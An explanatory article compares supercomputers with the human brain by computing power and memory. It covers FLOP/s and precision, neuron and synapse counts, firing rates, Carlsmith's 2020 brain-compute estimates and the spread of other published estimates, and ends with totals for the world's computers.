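# Supercomputers and the human brain compared by computing power and data volume

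## What is counted in a computer and in a brain

Comparisons between supercomputers and the human brain set a property of a machine, such as its arithmetic speed or memory size, against an estimate of the same property for a brain. They are about as old as electronic computing. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 (10 billion) to 10^15 (1 quadrillion) binary digits (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*). Later writers used such comparisons to forecast when machines would match human intelligence, or to argue that machines already had the capacity to do so. Most of these comparisons use the same few quantities, which are known with much more certainty for machines than for brains.

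### Speed, precision and memory in a computer

The usual measure of a computer's speed is the number of floating-point operations it performs each second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, in which significant digits are multiplied by a base raised to a power, as in 6.02 × 10^23. One floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. Carlsmith (2020) uses this definition in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

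FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train. A V100, a chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020 and performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, could classify the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second and complete the training in a little over a day, provided it was never idle.

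Older work often uses instructions per second, usually in millions (MIPS). An instruction is a single step of a program, such as adding two numbers, copying a number from memory, comparing two values or jumping to another part of the program. Because these steps differ so much, instructions can't be converted to FLOPs at a fixed rate. Published figures for the brain have the same problem, since they are given in calculations, bits and "synaptic operations" as well as FLOP/s. Carlsmith collected many of these figures and did not try to convert one unit into another.

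Precision is the number of binary digits (bits) used to store each number. A 64-bit floating-point number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about 7 and a 16-bit number about 3. Eight bits can distinguish only 256 values and four bits only 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory, so a chip built for them does more operations per second, and a FLOP/s figure means little without the precision. Linpack, the test behind the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, requires 64-bit arithmetic, while makers of AI chips tend to advertise speeds at 16, 8 or 4 bits. For the brain, Carlsmith cites estimates from a fraction of a bit to about 7 bits for the strength of a connection between neurons or the voltage of a neuron, and guesses that 8-bit operations would be adequate. A supercomputer's ranking and a brain estimate of this sort therefore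 count rather different operations, though both are given in FLOP/s.

A computer can also be limited by its memory, which holds the numbers and is measured in bytes of 8 bits, or by its memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers reach the arithmetic circuits, measured in bytes per second. When either falls short, the circuits wait. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory he needed to store the connection strengths in a brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Moving numbers can also take far more energy than adding them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, some 64,000 times as much. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times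 more energy than computation in the human cortex*, found a similar but smaller imbalance in living tissue.

Large numbers are written with metric prefixes, each a thousand times the one before. The last column below shows how long eight billion people, each doing one sum a second, would take to do what the machine does in one second.

| Prefix | FLOP/s | In words | Eight billion people would need |
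|---|---|---|---|
| giga | 10^9 | a billion | an eighth of a second |
| tera | 10^12 | a trillion | about 2 minutes |
| peta | 10^15 | a thousand trillion | about 35 hours |
| exa | 10^18 | a million trillion | about 4 years |
| zetta | 10^21 | a billion trillion | about 4,000 years |

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for receiving and sending signals. Its branching fibres, the dendrites, collect signals from other cells, and one longer fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep charged atoms at different concentrations inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions where a thin gap separates one neuron from the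 next. There the spike can release chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect, called the synaptic weight, changes with the past activity of both cells, which is part of how a brain learns. Neurons also signal through direct electrical junctions and through chemicals that diffuse more widely, and some neuroscientists think that the brain's non-neuronal cells take part as well.

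The standard count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues. It replaced a round figure of 100 billion that had no clear measurement behind it. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) re-examined the data, which came from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. The mean was 86.1 billion and the standard deviation 8.1 billion, so the 95% confidence interval for the true mean is 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or roughly 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count Goriely could find, from five women aged 71 to 84, had a mean of 67 billion and an interval of 61 to 73 billion. He found that age, sex and brain weight did not clearly explain the gap, and concluded that nobody knows the true number. This uncertainty matters less for a comparison with computers, because 61 and 99 billion differ by less than a factor of two and the other brain figures are much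 less precise.

Researchers estimate the number of synapses in the brain by multiplication, because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. About 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each gives 10^14 to 10^15, the range that Carlsmith adopts. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) halves the product because every synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. Measurements of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, offer a partial check. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, lists 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, a surface of 190,000 square millimetres and a thickness of 2.5 millimetres, which gives about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses for the cortex alone.

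Neurons can exceed 100 spikes a second in bursts, but Carlsmith reports that firing rates recorded in living animals usually fall between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* (2017) quotes means of 1.5 to 4. Recordings probably overstate the average rate, since active cells are easier to detect with an electrode than silent ones.

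Lennie avoided this bias by calculating from the energy supply. The human cortex burns enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, every minute. About half of that drives the membrane pumps. The pumps use most of their share to hold voltages steady when nothing fires, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 molecules a minute for spikes. They use about 2.2 billion molecules per spike, and Lennie put the number of neurons in the cortex at about 19 billion, so there is enough energy for 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or one every six seconds. When he changed several inputs together so that spikes would need less energy, the rate rose to 0.94. His result applies only to the cortex, which holds about 16 billion of the brain's commonly cited 86 billion neurons according to *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), and the rest of the brain may behave differently.

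Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, use a shorter calculation to reach an average of about 1 spike a second per neuron across the whole brain. They assume 10 watts of power, 10^11 neurons, 10^4 synapses per neuron and 10^-14 joules for each spike at each synapse. This gives 10^15 synapses in total. With 10^14, the same power would support 10 spikes a second. The synapse count and the firing rate therefore cannot be chosen independently. On these figures, a brain with 10^15 synapses and 10 spikes a second would need 100 watts. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy evidence and uses 0.1 to 1 spike a second.

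The brain uses about 20 watts, the figure that Wang (2026) repeats in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*. Lennie cites a median consumption of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute in young adults. At about 15.6 kilojoules per gram, this comes to 20 joules a second, or 20 watts. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019) gives a range of 15 to 25 watts, while *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) gives 12 watts for the brain and 21 million watts for the supercomputer Frontier. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy. According to *The restless brain* (2015), a mental task often raises the brain's energy consumption by less than 5%.

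### Why a FLOP/s figure for a brain is a translation

A chip's peak speed in FLOP/s is the number of floating-point operations its circuits can perform per clock tick, multiplied by the fixed number of ticks per second. This calculation doesn't work for a brain, because a spike is a pulse with no digits or exponent, and the brain has no central clock. Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe rhythms of about 5 to 80 cycles a second that emerge and dissolve in parallel in different regions. They repeat the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison between neurons, which peak at about 200 spikes a second, and processors, which tick about 2 billion times a second. But they add that clock speed alone is a poor guide to performance and that the brain does far more of its work in parallel.

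The synapses that store what an animal has learned also pass signals on, so the brain keeps its memory where it does its processing. A conventional computer, by contrast, moves numbers between memory and processor. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that neurons and synapses hold their own local state and work mainly when a spike arrives, whereas artificial networks typically recompute every part at every step. Some of a computer's FLOPs are therefore multiplications by zero that correspond to no event in a brain.

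Most people take several minutes to multiply two seven-digit numbers on paper, which works out at less than 0.01 FLOP/s. This figure is useless as a measure of the brain's computing power, because the same people can recognise a face in a fraction of a second.

The common way to estimate the brain's computing power in FLOP/s is to pick an event in the brain, such as a spike arriving at a synapse, decide how many FLOPs a computer would need to reproduce what matters about that event, and multiply by the number of events per second. Neuroscientists disagree about what matters, and Carlsmith's range for how much computing power would suffice is correspondingly wide, at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* is more critical and calls the assignment of FLOP/s to nervous systems "at least not trivial, or at worst a mismeasurement".

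That criticism is fair when applied to the claim that a brain "runs at" so many FLOP/s. It applies much less to an estimate of how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the same tasks, which is what "brain compute estimate" means from here on. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a steel bridge. There is no good answer to how many bricks the bridge is equivalent to, since it contains none, but one can study it and work out that, say, 100,000 bricks would be enough to build another bridge that carries the same traffic.

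### Capacity, capability and hardware parity

Capacity is how much a system can process or store, regardless of its use. Capability is which tasks the system can do, and how well. For example, a visitor can measure a restaurant kitchen's capacity by counting its twelve burners and four ovens, and that count stays the same if the cooks leave. Whether the kitchen can produce a good soufflé is a matter of capability, and depends on the recipes and the cooks.

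People who compare computers with brains often run together three questions that nobody would confuse in the kitchen:

- How much can the hardware do? (How many burners are there?)
- How much does a given task need? (How many burners does a wedding dinner for 200 take?)
- Does anyone have the software? (Does anyone know the recipes?)

A FLOP/s rating gives an upper limit on how many operations a computer's hardware can perform per second. Shiller (2026) points out in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that counts of basic operations depend heavily on how much of the hardware is in use. The brain also has idle capacity. Lennie calculates that the cortex has only enough energy for about 1 in 312 neurons to fire strongly (10 spikes in a fifth of a second) at any one time.

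A brain compute estimate gives an amount of computing power that should be enough for the brain's tasks, though a more efficient design might need less. The estimate also applies only if memory and bandwidth are adequate, so even a reliable one would not show that a particular machine could do those tasks.

We can't tell from computing power or data volume whether the software exists. Software here includes trained networks as well as hand-written programs, and producing it can take far more computation than running it. Training ResNet-152 took a billion times as much computation as using it to classify one picture. Before training, the network would have used just as many FLOP per picture on the same chip but recognised nothing.

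Hardware parity is the point at which a machine's FLOP/s equals a chosen estimate of the brain's computing power. Past that point, writers often divide the machine's FLOP/s by the estimate and give the result in brain-equivalents, a unit of capacity rather than a count of minds. The result depends heavily on the estimate chosen. A machine of 10^18 FLOP/s amounts to 10 brain-equivalents if the estimate is 10^17 FLOP/s, and to 100,000 if it is 10^13.

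## Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power that would match a brain

The 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s in that example are the ends of the range that Carlsmith considers most plausible for the human brain. Most earlier estimates take up a few lines and barely justify their inputs. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and set out the case for and against each step of his estimate. He warns that the experts were not a representative sample of neuroscientists, and that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

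The brain's tasks, for Carlsmith, are all the cognitive tasks that a human brain can perform, such as writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. Only inputs and outputs count, so the computer need not be conscious. He estimated the FLOP/s that would be enough in four ways:

- The mechanistic method: multiply the brain's signalling events by the FLOPs needed to reproduce each, as described above.
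- The functional method: find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already approximate, and scale up its FLOP/s to the whole brain.
- The limit method: use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set a ceiling.
- The communication method: start from the rate at which neurons pass signals to one another.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith relies mainly on the mechanistic method, which comes down to one multiplication:

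FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike

The low end is 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high end is 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17.

The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of 10 to this range. Recent work by Goriely and by Zhou and colleagues has hardly changed either estimate. The remaining factor of 100 comes from the FLOPs per spike, which nobody can measure directly.

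The argument for a single FLOP is that a spike either arrives at a synapse or doesn't. If it arrives, it shifts the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synaptic weight, and a computer can reproduce this by adding the weight to a stored number. But channels in the receiving cell open and close over some 20 milliseconds, so the effect of a spike changes over time. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOPs to model that change. Synapses are also unreliable, and some release their chemicals on fewer than a tenth of the spikes that reach them. Carlsmith thinks this randomness would take little computation to imitate, and sets his upper figure at 100 FLOPs to allow for it and for anything else the single-FLOP model omits.

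The estimate depends more on a less obvious choice, whether to count updates to synapses that have not received a spike. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, usually a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and the lower figure is already at the top of Carlsmith's range. At his firing rates, a synapse receives a spike in at most one millisecond out of a thousand. He regards the other updates as waste that a better program would avoid, but admits that this assumption is "doing a lot of work".

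A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, which should reduce the computing power needed for this step. But a neuron could fire at any moment, so most programs check each one many times a second, and the computing power needed also depends on how much detail each check includes.

| Model of one neuron | FLOPs per step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
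|---|---|---|
| Rectifier, as in many AI systems: passes on a positive total and turns a negative one into zero | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model: two equations that reproduce many known firing patterns | 13 every millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model: equations for the currents through the cell's membrane | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |

Carlsmith considers the Izhikevich model a reasonable default and thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more than the brain's tasks require. His main evidence is that simple models often predict real spikes fairly well. In one review he cites, these models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. However, these results came from neurons in a dish, where experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites.

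### What learning, dendrites and glia might add

A program with fixed synaptic weights could use old skills but would have trouble acquiring new ones. The simplest rules for changing the weights, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. Carlsmith guesses, very loosely, that this multiplies the computation by 2 to 30. All of these estimates fit within 100 FLOPs per spike.

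Slower changes should take little computing power. In adult mice, 3 to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps that carry most synapses) disappear over two weeks, and about as many form. If 5% of 10^15 human synapses disappeared in that time, the brain would lose about 40 million a second. A program could use a million FLOPs for each loss and still need only about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The harder cases are fast chemical changes inside synapses, which biologists understand poorly. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording also suggested to Carlsmith that neurons may learn by adjusting their ion channels, which far outnumber synapses. Carlsmith counts learning among his largest uncertainties.

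Dendrites are another. They can produce spikes of their own, and in one set of recordings from living animals these were five to ten times as frequent as spikes from the cell body. A branch may therefore process its inputs before passing on the result. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the branching shape limits how much computation this adds. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOPs and turning the sum into an output takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the neuron instead has ten branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply a 10-FLOP step of their own, the total rises only to 1,120. A tree can't have more such branches than inputs, so the FLOP count can grow at most about elevenfold.

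That argument works if the program was already going to process every input at every time step, but it is much weaker for a program that only acts when a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets about one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process. Updating 100 branches every millisecond would take at least 100 FLOPs. Carlsmith acknowledges this gap and replies that most models of dendrites use fewer branches and that a program may not have to update them so often.

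The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from work by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, published in 2021 after circulating as a preprint. They trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each to predict the model's spikes to the millisecond. One hidden layer was enough when they removed from the model the currents that pass through NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the voltage already present. Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

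This scaling treats every neuron as a large cortical one, although the cortex holds only about 16 billion neurons and most of the others are small cells with few synapses. The total for the cortex alone would be about 3 × 10^20, still some 3,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. A smaller network might predict a neuron as well, and Beniaguev and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound. A neuron could also be hard to predict without being able to compute much, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that forecasts it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living cortical neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If that worked, Carlsmith would take it as very strong evidence that simple models leave out too much.

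The brain's non-neuronal cells, called glia, probably add less. They can affect behaviour: in zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes detect that the animal's actions are failing and trigger a change of behaviour. But glia are only about as numerous as neurons, and each uses about 3% as much energy, so even if modelling a glial cell took as much computing power as modelling a neuron, the total would at most roughly double. The argument for leaving out electrical synapses, where current flows directly from one neuron to the next, is weaker. A program may have to update these every millisecond, whereas an ordinary synapse gets a spike about once a second. Electrical synapses would then take up most of the computing power unless they were at least 1,000 times rarer than ordinary ones. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard them as minor.

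The mechanistic method can also give far too high a figure. The V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it took 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, when the chip performs only 10^14. Modelling every neuron may likewise be more detailed than necessary. In local networks of thousands of neurons, activity seems to vary along only about ten independent dimensions, which suggests that many neurons carry the same information. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

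### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, suits the functional method because researchers can control the light that goes in and record the spikes that come out. About a million ganglion cells carry its output to the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that each cell reports an edge or a movement in its own part of the scene. His robot-vision programs needed about 100 calculations for each detection, and he allowed for ten detections a second per cell. This gives 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations a second for the retina.

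The brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, so Moravec's figure for the retina implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. His figure is incomplete because the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changing light and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. More recent artificial networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells imply 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

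These higher figures are uncertain. One of the networks, trained on salamander retinas, does most of its arithmetic in a first layer that all the cells share. It needs about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell if it predicts the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, but would need only about 10^7 per cell if it predicted 2,500. Carlsmith uses the lower figure but says he has no clear way to choose. The retina also learns less than the rest of the brain and has fewer connections and feedback loops, so scaling up from it could miss much of what the brain does.

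The same method can be applied to the visual cortex by comparing it with EfficientNet-B2, a network that classifies pictures. The network needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so it would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex contains roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex did nothing but classify pictures, and the network did it equally well, scaling up by neuron count would give 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

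Neither condition holds. When researchers showed pictures to monkeys and recorded 307 neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, the picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only 166 of them. In mice, neurons in this area also respond to the animal's own movements. The network sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, but people can tell apart far more, down to a particular mug. If classification makes up 1% of the work of the visual cortex and matching people would take ten times as many FLOPs, the estimate rises a thousandfold, to between 10^14 and 10^15, but nobody knows whether those two numbers are right.

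In 2019, K. Eric Drexler compared several AI systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text with the brain's resources for similar work. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. Carlsmith treats the visual-cortex estimates as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not far too low. He gives even less weight to the retina networks, which give higher estimates.

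### Limits from energy and communication

Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost distinction has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings, in the form of heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so each erasure costs at least

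1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules.

A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. In 2016, Anders Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10^22, based on an energy of 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The formula gives that energy if the base-10 logarithm of 2 is used instead of the natural logarithm, so his limit is probably a little more than twice the correct value.

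Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s takes two more assumptions. The first is about how many bits each FLOP erases. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only the sum turns 16 bits into at most 9, which erases at least 7. At that rate, 20 watts would power about 10^21 additions a second in an ideal computer. The second assumption is that no useful process in the brain erases few bits but takes many FLOPs to simulate. This could be false, because a process that loses no information needs no erasures, however hard it is to simulate. Milk swirling in a cup of coffee uses very little energy, but tracking its molecules would take a vast number of FLOPs.

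The brain probably operates far below this ceiling. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. If the same were true of the whole brain, it would handle roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second. Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to require more FLOP/s than the limit method allows, though he doesn't consider the method conclusive.

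Carlsmith covers the communication method only briefly and didn't check its figures. The main example is *Brain performance in FLOPS* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It uses a supercomputer test that measures how many links, or edges, a machine follows through a large network each second, in units of "traversed edges per second" (TEPS). Counting each spike at a synapse as one traversed edge, AI Impacts estimated the brain's performance at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight supercomputers had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

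This isn't really independent evidence, because the TEPS figure is again the number of synapses multiplied by a firing rate. The supercomputer ratio is about 530 FLOPs per spike, while the mechanistic method allows 1 to 100. The 530 reflects how engineers balance arithmetic against communication in supercomputers, and AI Impacts has not investigated whether a brain has a similar balance.

### "Enough", "required" and "equivalent"

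Carlsmith puts the odds at better than even that a computer with 10^15 FLOP/s has enough computing power to match people at the brain's tasks. It would still need suitable software, and he warns that writing it could be very difficult. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

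Carlsmith deliberately switches from "enough" to "required." Let M be the smallest number of FLOP/s with which some program could do everything a brain can do. A number is enough if it is at least M, and required if it is at most M. Carlsmith thinks M is probably no more than 10^15, so a computer may need less than that. He puts the chance that M exceeds 10^21 at less than one in ten.

It is much easier to show that an amount of computation is enough for a task than to show that it is required, because the first takes one working method and the second means ruling out every better one. For example, long multiplication shows that about a million single-digit multiplications are enough to multiply two 1,024-digit numbers. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov suspected that no method could do much better, but in 1960 a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found one that needs 59,049. The brain is also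 only one way of doing its tasks, and it evolved with slow, unreliable cells and a limited energy supply, so there may well be more efficient ways to do them.

"Equivalent" is the least clear of the three words. For the V100, it could mean the 10^14 FLOP/s the chip performs or the 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s it might take to imitate its transistors. For a brain, it could mean the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, by a method that resembles the brain's, or with software that engineers could realistically find. Carlsmith thinks each meaning has problems, so he doesn't offer a figure for the brain's equivalent.

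### Why other estimates run from 10^12 to 10^28

AI Impacts lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, though it hasn't substantially reviewed the literature since 2015 and says some of the estimates don't look credible. Much of the spread comes from people answering different questions.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computing power needed to emulate a human brain, which means copying its mechanism closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Since nobody knew how close the copy had to be, the paper gives estimates for several levels of detail. A network of spiking neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s. Adding the currents and voltages within each neuron ("electrophysiology") raises this to 10^22, and adding the concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell ("metabolome") raises it to 10^25. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation,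 most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere in this range, but people who attend such a workshop are not a neutral sample.

Their full list runs from 10^15, for a model that averages over groups of neurons, to 10^43, for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. Both figures describe the same brain, and they differ by a factor of 10^28 only because the second model has to copy much more of the mechanism. Henry Markram's figure of 4 × 10^29, for a real-time molecular simulation of the brain, is also at the detailed end. None of the higher figures conflicts with Carlsmith's, because a computer could do the brain's tasks without tracking its molecules.

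The lower estimates depend more on their inputs. Max Tegmark multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections and 1 spike a second to get 10^15 FLOP/s. In 1998, Bostrom assumed half as many connections but 100 spikes a second with 5 bits each, and got about 10^17 operations. Robert Freitas assumed only 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes a second, which gave 10^14 bits a second. He then divided by 64, the number of bits a supercomputer uses for each number, to get near 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom's firing rate is almost certainly too high. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body.

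In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers gave a high estimate that was not for emulation. He argued that the usual method of multiplying synapses by spikes leaves out most of what neurons do. He likened a neuron that has dendritic spikes to a small convolutional network, a type of artificial network common in image recognition, and estimated about 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. He called this a lower bound because it left out the processing that proteins and genes carry out inside the cell.

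The argument about dendrites is serious, and later work by Beniaguev and colleagues supported it. Dettmers's numbers are less convincing. He gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, a tenth of Carlsmith's lowest figure, but he also gives the average neuron in the cerebellum 25,000, which would make about 1,600 trillion in the cerebellum alone. He attributes almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum. That would be strange, because according to Carlsmith the cerebellum makes up about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less than 10% of its energy, and most of its neurons have comparatively few synapses.

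The table lists the main estimates, from the lowest to the highest. Some of them are in calculations rather than FLOP/s.

| Estimate | What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas | Handle the brain's signals as 64-bit numbers | about 10^12 |
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled up | Detect edges and motion, extended to the whole brain | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | Reproduce the signalling that matters for tasks | 10^13 to 10^17 |
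| Drexler | Match the brain's basic functional capacity | under 10^15 |
| Tegmark | Process each spike at each synapse | 10^15 |
| AI Impacts, communication method | Match the brain's signal traffic | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Retina networks, scaled up | Predict the spikes of ganglion cells, extended to the whole brain | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Bostrom (1998) | Process each spike, at 100 a second | 10^17 |
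| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | Emulate neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Dettmers | Reproduce processing in dendrites as well as spikes | 10^21 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up | Predict every neuron's spikes to the millisecond | 2 × 10^21 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | Emulate currents within each neuron | 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | Emulate the cell's chemistry | 10^25 |
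| Markram | Simulate the brain's molecules in real time | 4 × 10^29 |

### Whether the brain's work can be counted in operations at all

Some critics think these numbers are meaningless, because a brain works with continuous voltages, is full of noise and depends on a body. A reader's comment on the AI Impacts page adds a good example. Simulating a few large molecules surrounded by a couple of thousand smaller ones takes a powerful computer, while even an old, cheap chip can perfectly imitate the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. Yet the molecules don't do more meaningful computation than the Z80. The computing power needed to simulate something is therefore a poor measure of how much computing it does.

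This objection doesn't apply to an estimate of the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks, because that estimate doesn't depend on how the brain does them. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining up to about 200 million positions a second. The match showed that this was enough to beat him, even though nobody knew how many positions Kasparov's brain examined, or whether it examined positions at all.

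Other critics deny that any computer could do everything a brain does. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They claimed that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true, so the mathematician can't be following a fixed program. If they were right, no number of FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain. The usual reply is that the statement is guaranteed to be true only if the rules are consistent, and people can't be sure that their own reasoning is consistent. Carlsmith doesn't enter this argument, but assumes that a sufficiently powerful conventional computer can do the brain's tasks and notes that most scientists agree.

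## All listed supercomputers together against one brain

Two comparisons from 2011 set the combined computing power of many computers against that of a single brain. Both assumed that the brain performs 10^17 operations a second, the top of the range that Carlsmith later considered most plausible. One estimated that the world's computers had matched a brain by 1999, but the other estimated that the 500 fastest supercomputers of 2011 together had only half a brain's computing power.

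### The world's computers in 2007

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López published the first comparison in *Science* (text reproduced in Leitl, 2011). They estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second in 2007. They described this as "in the same ballpark area" as the maximum of 10^17 nerve impulses that one brain can produce each second. Hilbert (2011) wrote on his website that the computers matched the maximum nerve impulses of one person in 1999 and of 64 people in 2007.

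The total was estimated from 1,120 sources by multiplying the number of devices of each kind by their typical speed. It covered general-purpose computers, defined as those whose users could decide what to do with them, including personal computers, servers, supercomputers, games consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators. Calculators made up 41% of the total in 1986, and games consoles had reached 25% by 2007. Supercomputers never made up more than 0.5%, so on this count all the supercomputers of 2007 together carried out less than a third of 10^17 instructions per second.

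The total depends heavily on which chips and which hours are counted. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (Hilbert and López, 2012) added a sample of chips built for one kind of job, such as graphics processors and the controllers inside cars and microwave ovens. This raised the 2007 figure to 1.96 × 10^20, or almost 2,000 brains. But most computers sit idle most of the time. Counting only the hours in which people were using them reduced the general-purpose total to between 5.8 and 9.1% of its full value, or about 4 to 6 brains.

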